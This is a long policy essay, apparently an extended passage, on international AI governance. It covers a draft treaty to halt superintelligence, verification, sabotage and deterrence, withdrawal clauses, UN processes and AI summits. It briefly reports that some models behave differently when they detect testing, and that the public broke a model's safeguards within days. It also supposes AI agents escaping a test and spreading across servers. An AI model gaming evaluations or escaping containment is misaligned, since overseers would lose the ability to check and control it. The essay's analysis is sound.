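AI may speed up the research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not yet capable enough to advance the field much on their own, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026) reports that AI now writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, up from a few per cent in early 2025. This doesn't show that AI can invent better algorithms, but governments that signed a treaty today might also have to monitor how people use finished models, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting training.

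### Catching cheats without starting a war

The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum abroad to make secret projects hard to hide. This approach has some historical support, since Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

A member could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory, just as the Security Council's permanent members can block action against themselves. In practice, the two countries would have to rely on their own spies and satellites to check on each other.

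If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. These measures would also apply to countries outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force in this way. They cite the 2025 air strikes on Iran and Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Bombing a data centre in Russia could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent, and the evidence behind the attack might be wrong. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but either founding member could block a finding against itself.

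Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, propose deterrence without a treaty. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It needs no inspectors, but governments would have to recognise a dangerous project from outside, and sabotage would become the main safeguard instead of the last resort.

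### Who would control the controllers?

The draft gives most of its members very little power. The United States and China could amend it by agreement, and the change would take effect immediately for all members. Other members could only make recommendations. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which critics call unequal, doesn't let two countries change every member's obligations on their own.

Countries would also start from unequal positions. A company that already had an advanced model could keep using it, but a country without one could not lawfully train an equally capable one. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead as a drawback of their plan. Chinese officials, however, might notice that American companies would keep their better models while Chinese companies had to stop trying to match them. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's review, conclude from the Baruch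 Plan that rivals won't regard an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

A report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, argues for a system centred on the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ÓhÉigeartaigh, argues that export controls haven't effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Smaller countries would have more say in a UN-centred system. But the UN couldn't make the United States or China open its data centres, so the two governments would still have to reach their own agreement.

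The agreement could also strengthen governments against their own citizens, because officials would gain new powers to track researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That would be far worse, but it would require a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely. The surveillance, by contrast, would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

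### When would the limits end?

The draft treaty has no end date. It suggests lifting the limits once researchers have succeeded for years in making AI pursue its intended goals, experts agree that the same methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

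The agreements that Finke surveyed offer no model for such conditions, because they deal mainly with time limits and with countries that want to leave:

| Agreement | Duration | How a member can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months' notice | North Korea announced its withdrawal |
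| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months' notice | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | A year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| START, on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | Six months' notice | Later treaties replaced it, and the last expired in 2026 |
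| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | No end date | A year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | A year's notice, with no exit during a war | Nobody has left |

No country has ever left the ozone agreements, although leaving is easy. This suggests that benefits keep members in a treaty more reliably than barriers to leaving do. Members might be less likely to stay in an AI treaty, because a country that left could hope to gain a decisive advantage.

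A good condition for lifting the limits would reflect the danger, and everyone could tell when it had been met. Finke finds that these aims often conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a much better indicator, but experts would argue about whether it was enough. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

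Tests of AI safeguards can mislead. In one case, invited testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get an AI to answer dangerous requests, and found no single method that defeated its safeguards on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty's members had relied on the first result, they might have lifted its limits on AI too early.

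Finke recommends a five-year agreement with limits from the start. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a large AI data centre. Finke reasons that members may have to respond quickly if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

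Governments would probably join this agreement more readily than the one by Scher and colleagues. But a government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposed condition until the five years ran out. Finke also assumes that the agreement would limit only computation. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would be 243 times (3^5) as efficient after five years. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, about half the figure for training Grok 4.

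### What waiting would cost

A halt would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. On the very optimistic assumption that superintelligence could prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a ten-year delay would allow 300 million preventable deaths, equal to 3.7% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it allowed if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 3.7 percentage points.

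Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' median of 10% could easily think that a halt would reduce the risk enough, but someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% could not, because the entire risk would then be smaller than the reduction needed. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, and so would doubts about whether superintelligence would save so many people. The draft treaty would also keep today's chatbots and specialised medical AI available, so people would lose less by waiting. The disagreement about probabilities therefore matters more here than the details of the treaty.

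### Less demanding proposals

Other proposals restrict less, or need fewer countries to begin:

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency on the IAEA model | Nothing by itself; it would check limits that governments set | Countries with large data centres, above all the United States and China |
| Joint laboratory | Advanced AI development outside the shared project | The leading countries and companies, which would give up their own projects |
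| Red lines | Particular abilities or uses of AI | As many governments as possible, including those with leading developers |
| Coordinated slowing | The speed at which developers build more capable models | A few leading companies at first, then their governments |

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most of the works Hatz reviews on this idea stress its limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and how quickly AI changes. Many propose combining features of several institutions instead. This seems sensible, since inspectors are useful only after governments have agreed on what to inspect.

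Supporters of a joint laboratory often point to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. A shared project would end the race between companies, and its members could slow down without losing to a competitor. But it would need even more trust than an inspectorate. Finke warns that it might also become more powerful than many of the countries that paid for it. A country whose participation was essential could hold up the project by refusing to join.

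"Red lines" are agreed prohibitions, such as bans on AI that copies itself without permission or controls nuclear weapons. At the UN in September 2025, Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, announced a call for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December. More than 150 German professors made a similar appeal in 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung.

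Red lines prohibit dangerous uses or abilities directly, whereas limits on computation rely on a rough measure of danger. Banning a use, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, does not require measuring what a model can do. Banning an ability is harder, because developers usually discover what a model can do only after training it, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote a 2023 proposal for a worldwide limit on computation, wants to prohibit superintelligence altogether. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

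The most modest request comes from inside the industry. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies asked the US government to work with other countries on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The statement does not specify when these tools should be used. According to Berliner Zeitung, the employees turned to governments because a company that stops alone loses customers, money and staff to its rivals.

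Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On 30 November Amodei asked for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but it gives very little time to solve problems that Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

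On the same day, OpenAI proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise the limit as safeguards improve. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour before building a more powerful one. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

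OpenAI wants to compare models using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely pieces, so a lower figure is better. Developers could compare their figures only if they used the same text and divided it up in the same way. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking while hardly improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous change.

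These promises would bind only the companies that made them, and each could withdraw if a competitor pulled ahead. They could still help prepare for a treaty. Scher and colleagues imagine governments starting with joint declarations and secure lines of communication, then warning each other before large training runs, and only later accepting limits. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing would be one of the early steps. Governments could also start counting chips now, before they agree on any limit, because each year of new production makes the task harder.

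## The dispute between preventing catastrophe and sharing development

People who argue about governing a new technology usually see it either mainly as a danger that governance should limit or mainly as a means to development that governance should spread fairly. Most governments hold both views but emphasise one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to satisfy both by including a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and its members still argue about whether the exporting countries have honoured that right.

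### Four points of difference

| | Risk framing | Development framing |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts most? | Everyone alive, and often people not yet born | People who are poor or excluded today |
| Over what time? | Decades or centuries | Years, with the current UN goals due in 2030 |
| What should governance do? | Restrict dangerous work and check that the limits hold | Spread equipment, skills and money |
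| Who should decide? | Mostly the countries that have the technology, with expert advice | All countries, usually through the UN |

Governments often don't fit the table. African governments want to ban solar geoengineering, which is a restriction, but they also want the UN to decide. The Trump administration fits neither column because it opposes most limits on AI and most UN involvement in it. The two sides' time horizons also differ less when people expect a disaster soon. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within ten years is worried about people alive now, including the poor.

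### Two resolutions and a compact

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on international cooperation in capacity building, which means giving countries the skills, equipment and institutions to use and oversee a technology.

The American resolution urges governments not to use AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. Mills (2026) writes in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that the resolution requires human rights protections, but the Assembly can only recommend them. The Chinese resolution is mostly about help for developing countries. It also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which would be hard to reconcile with American limits on chip exports.

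The two countries were less divided than this suggests. Each supported the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Both resolutions exclude military AI, neither mentions extinction, and even the American one has sustainable development in its title. The two governments were competing for developing countries' support, and neither asked them to help prevent a catastrophe.

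The Global Digital Compact, which accompanied the Pact for the Future that September, led to the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue. In the Compact, governments promised to identify and reduce risks, and to keep technology under human oversight in ways that advance sustainable development. They also asked the Secretary-General for ways to fund capacity building through voluntary contributions, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. The Compact covers both preventing harm and sharing development, but it doesn't specify what governments should do when safety and access conflict.

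### From Bletchley to Delhi

A separate series of AI summits began with a clear focus on danger and gradually lost it:

| Summit | Official name | Main emphasis | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Dangers of the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU at leaders' level, 27 and the EU at ministers' level; China signed neither text |
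| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Sharing the benefits | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China |

At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, though they also mentioned helping developing countries. In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on defining when an AI risk becomes severe, and 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris statement focused much more on access and sustainability. Britain refused to sign partly because it thought the statement neglected national security, while the American government was more worried about excessive regulation.

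The Delhi summit was the first of these held in a developing country, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all. Its seven themes include human capital and broader access to AI. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed at first and that critics found the text too generic to protect the public. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that the list later grew to 91 countries and organisations and that the declaration is voluntary.

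The number of signatories more than tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, partly because organisers invited more countries, but a declaration that requires nothing is also easy to sign. This growth is therefore poor evidence that governments agree on what to do about AI. Even the Bletchley declaration didn't limit any model, so governments changed what they discussed without changing what they had to do.

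### What governments asked for in 2026

Before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, the UN spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics, civil society groups and technical specialists, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology. ITU gives only the order of the priorities, so the gap between first and second place may have been small. Respondents also chose to take part, so the consultation is weaker evidence than a representative survey.

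The governments' answer is understandable because most UN members are developing countries, and few of them have a company whose models they could restrict. They can do much more about their own shortage of engineers and computers. Cass-Beggs also pointed out at the UN's disaster meeting in 2023 that the ministries that handle AI tend to promote it.

Some civil society groups wanted more than capacity building. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked the Dialogue to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law that gives every country duties but richer countries heavier ones. The Forum argues that the digital economy has extracted wealth from the Global South and that AI governance should help correct this.

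According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation. Loss of control over AI was not among them, although the UN's own panel had warned about it the week before.

### Who has the computing power

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives figures for how unevenly countries share the means of building AI:

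| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

About 79% of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and their countries host 10% of this computing power. The United States has about 4% of the people and 75% of the computing power. Per person, it has roughly 140 times as much as the countries in the last column. These figures exclude secret and smaller clusters. A company in Kenya can rent computers in Virginia, but their owner can raise the price or cut the company off, and an American government could order the owner to do so.

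Private companies made 91% of the notable models, so even a government with a powerful computer industry doesn't have full control. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. According to the United Nations, delegations from 163 countries came to the Geneva Dialogue, which gave more countries a chance to speak but no say in what companies build.

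### The fund that doesn't exist yet

In 2025 Guterres sent the General Assembly options for financing capacity building. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several. Under one, lenders would forgive part of a country's debt if it spent that money on AI capacity. Under another, the fund would issue bonds and repay them from donors' later contributions, so it could spend the money sooner. The fund could also release grants only as countries met agreed targets, as the Multilateral Fund did with India.

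At the Delhi summit, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a fund that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power (Anews, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In July the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said it was too early to discuss figures and that the matter would go to the session starting in September (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). On 23 November, Guterres still described the fund as something he had proposed (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). The UN does support a network of 27 training and research centres.

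The proposed $3 billion fund would not change who leads in AI. Divided equally among the 118 countries outside the main discussions, it would give each about $25 million. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 800 Nvidia H100 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. If the whole fund were spent on one cluster, the cluster would have 96,000 chips and could train a model like Grok 4 in about two months. According to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*, venture capitalists invested $258.7 billion in AI in 2025, 86 times the size of the fund.

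The fund could still do a lot of good, because useful AI often needs much less computing power than frontier AI. The panel describes a programme in India that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. It saved thousands from blindness, but only because there were already clinics to treat the people it identified. A poor country might therefore gain more from nurses and reliable electricity than from a large computer.

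### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the risk framing often say that it distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination, fraud and fake sexual images. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both.

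Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to cherry-pick results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers.

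Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which suggests that the two concerns do not compete for a fixed amount of attention. Whatever they had read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

The experiments measured what people said soon after reading some headlines. They didn't test the effects of years of coverage, or what happens when a parliament has time for only one AI bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that questions about official agendas, funding and regulators' attention remain open. An essay about the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that people should generally assume that claims that one worry distracts from another are false. That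 goes too far, because even if readers can worry about two things at once, a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between problems.

Other versions of the complaint say that talk of extinction fuels hype, attracts investment and gives technology executives more influence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds several doubtful. For example, ChatGPT's success could explain the rise in both investment and fear. The paper accepts, however, that executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

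The risk framing may also fail to move the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found evidence that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Campaigners who want strict limits on AI may therefore have a practical reason to talk about the harms their critics want discussed.

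### Does risk talk protect the leaders' advantage?

Another complaint is that limits based on speculative dangers fall hardest on countries that are behind in technology. Estimates of the risk from AI vary so much that a government could choose a high one to justify a restriction it wanted for commercial reasons. Developing countries saw something similar when exporters of nuclear equipment made an exception for India but refused other countries.

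The UN panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. A country that depends on foreign AI could then lose access over a dispute unrelated to safety. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further by letting some companies keep their advanced models while prohibiting companies elsewhere from matching them.

A useful test of a limit's purpose is whether it also applies to the country that proposes it. The Montreal Protocol easily meets this test, since rich countries cut their own CFCs first. American controls on chip exports do much worse, because they slow Chinese companies without slowing American ones. The danger from AI is real even if governments exploit it, and a restriction adopted for selfish reasons can still reduce risk. But other countries have good reason to want more than the leading country's assurance that a restriction is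 meant for safety.

### An argument that needs no future people

Critics also associate the risk framing with longtermism and with claims that trillions of possible future lives outweigh the needs of the poor. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments don't need this view to justify spending much more on prevention. They use the same ordinary cost-benefit analysis the American government uses to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost.

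They sketch a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe killed all 330 million Americans, then:

330 million × 0.001 = 330,000 expected American lives saved

$400 billion ÷ 330,000 ≈ $1.2 million per life

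When Shulman and Thornley wrote, American agencies were willing to spend about $12 million to save a life. At that value, the programme would easily pass a cost-benefit test, even without counting people abroad or not yet born. They see it as an advantage that their argument has a limit, since a democratic government can't ask voters for extreme sacrifices on behalf of people who may never exist.

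The weak point is the estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement, not a measurement. If the true reduction were ten times smaller, saving each life would cost $12 million and the programme would only break even. Experts disagree about the underlying risks by at least a factor of ten.

The same method helps explain why poorer governments have other priorities. A country that can afford only $300,000 to save a life would reject a programme that costs $1.2 million per life, even if it accepted every estimate of the danger. The argument therefore works best for rich countries, which also own most of the technology.

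### What the development framing leaves out

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would close schools, empty hospitals and interrupt trade. It could undo decades of development in a year, and the poorest people would have the least protection. Yet most development plans overlook this risk, as the Sendai Framework's targets do, because averages such as income and life expectancy barely reflect the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened.

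Suppose a new technology raises a country's growth from 3% a year to 4%. After 20 years, income would be 2.19 times its starting level instead of 1.81 times. Now suppose the technology also carries some chance of destroying the country and reducing its income to zero. A government that looked only at average expected income would accept the technology as long as that chance was below about 17%:

1 − 1.81/2.19 ≈ 17%

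Almost nobody would take that gamble with their own family. The calculation treats the loss of everything only as a large fall in income and leaves out the deaths. UNDRR's idea of risk-informed development is meant to correct this, but planners would still have to quantify the danger.

Framing AI as a development issue can also lead people to assume too readily that more AI is better. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticises the UN for treating limited access mainly as a shortage to overcome, and for giving opportunities and capacity priority in Geneva over safety and human rights. It asks which companies and investors gain when a risky technology spreads. Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* makes a related complaint. A fund for poorer countries that spent most of its money on American cloud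 services would widen access while increasing those countries' dependence.

Ordinary harm from AI may raise the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social effects of today's systems could make other disasters worse. For example, a population that can't tell real warnings from fake ones would respond badly to a pandemic. The argument is plausible for a global catastrophe, though nobody has measured how much these effects add to the risk of extinction. It gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about disinformation now.

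### Can sustainable development include survival?

Bostrom tried to reconcile the two aims in 2013 by redefining sustainability. People usually call a society sustainable if it could carry on in the same way for a very long time. He thought a society should instead aim for a sustainable trajectory, a path that leads to safety.

He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-flight. A rocket can stand on the launch pad indefinitely or stay in orbit, but halfway up it is burning fuel it can't replace. Throttling back to save fuel would make it crash. By this reasoning, a country might do better to use resources quickly to develop vaccines and clean energy than to use them slowly and remain vulnerable.

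Bostrom thinks governance should speed up some technologies and delay others, rather than only restrict them. But nobody knows what a permanently safe civilisation would look like, so a government could excuse almost any harm today by claiming it was necessary to reach one. Poor countries might also ask why they should trust a route to safety chosen by the countries that have used most of the resources so far.

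Thomas Cernev and Richard Fenner argued in a 2020 paper in *Futures* that some of the UN's development goals are foundational, because progress on others depends on them, and that achieving these would reduce global risk. Clean water and working clinics make it easier to contain an epidemic. Educated officials and honest courts help a country respond to almost any emergency.

In Liu and colleagues' terms, this sort of development lowers vulnerability but does much less to reduce the hazard itself. The 17 goals set no limit on engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so a country could achieve all of them and still host the laboratory that started a pandemic. Industrial growth can also raise the risk if it depends on coal or produces many poorly supervised laboratories. Development goals therefore help with prevention but can't replace limits on particular technologies.

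### Where the conflict is only apparent

In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said safety and inclusion were inseparable because a country that can't understand or regulate AI can't protect its people. Participants asked for help in keeping the most advanced AI under human control. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they also proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

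Some kinds of technical capacity help both to prevent catastrophe and to share development. Rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to figures quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. If AI agents escaped from a test and spread through servers in a country without such a team, the attack might go unnoticed for longer and endanger other countries too. The UN panel also reports that AI models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Testing models in those languages would protect local users and close a gap that attackers elsewhere could exploit.

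The governments behind the call to control advanced AI have also begun to combine preventing catastrophe with sharing development. Finland and Norway's declaration asks for mandatory testing before release and for scientific expertise in every region, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). It suggests exploring an international institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI reaches certain capabilities. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, 32 countries, including Kenya and South Africa, supported the declaration, up from 22.

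At Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risk within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, his envoy for technology, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would help countries build their own safety institutions, so it could satisfy both sides without resolving their hardest disagreements.

### Where the conflict is real

A chip used to forecast harvests can also train a dangerous model, and a government that exports chips can't be sure how the buyer will use them. The risk depends heavily on the number of chips. A regional pool of 1,000 H100s could do a lot for local hospitals and universities, but would take far too long to train a model like Grok 4. If the pool's members registered it and let inspectors see how they used it, the danger would be small. The conflict becomes serious when a country wants enough chips to compete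 with the leading companies, because a limit strict enough to keep everyone safe would also prevent that country from catching up.

When a company releases an open model, which anyone can download, a hospital can adapt it to a local language and keep patients' records in the building, and nobody abroad can switch it off. But the company loses control over misuse. The benefits clearly outweigh that risk for a model that translates school textbooks, but clearly not for one that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Countries will disagree most about models in between, and those without access to a good closed model have more to lose from caution.

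Poor countries would lose almost nothing today from a ban on mirror bacteria. A halt to developing more capable AI could deprive them of new medicines, even though they did not create the danger. Compensation could help, though it would be much harder to calculate than it was for CFCs. A temporary halt with guaranteed access to existing models would be fairer than a permanent one, but some countries would still be waiting for benefits that others already had.

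Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $49,000 per life saved worldwide, if the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone alive. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that preventing malaria saves a life for roughly $5,000. On those figures, a donor choosing between the two should buy mosquito nets, unless the donor gives weight to future generations or thinks the programme would reduce the risk about ten times as much as the estimate assumes. Governments don't usually face that choice, because money for nuclear safety or AI oversight would seldom have gone to malaria. But development budgets are small, and a fund that moved money from clinics to AI testing would ask poor people to pay for protection from a danger created elsewhere.

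### Who would make the decision?

Disagreement over who decides is harder to settle, because better evidence or more money wouldn't resolve it. Euronews reported that the General Assembly approved the membership of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In September 2026, at the Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international discussion must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China has been building its own alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Mills reports began in July with 29 signatories.

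A vote in which every country counts equally would give most of the power to governments without advanced AI. Their people would bear much of the harm from a disaster, so these governments have a strong claim to a say. But they can't make an American or Chinese company stop, and they might vote for wider access to dangerous technology. A deal between the United States and China could restrain the leading companies, but it would let two governments decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

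Power is also moving away from governments. At Bridgetown, Guterres said it was passing to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. President Macron argued there that companies should have to accept basic safety principles before they can sell in a market. Poorer countries could set this condition together, even without advanced AI of their own, because companies want to sell to their customers. They would have more influence if they also had engineers who could check whether a company was keeping its promises.
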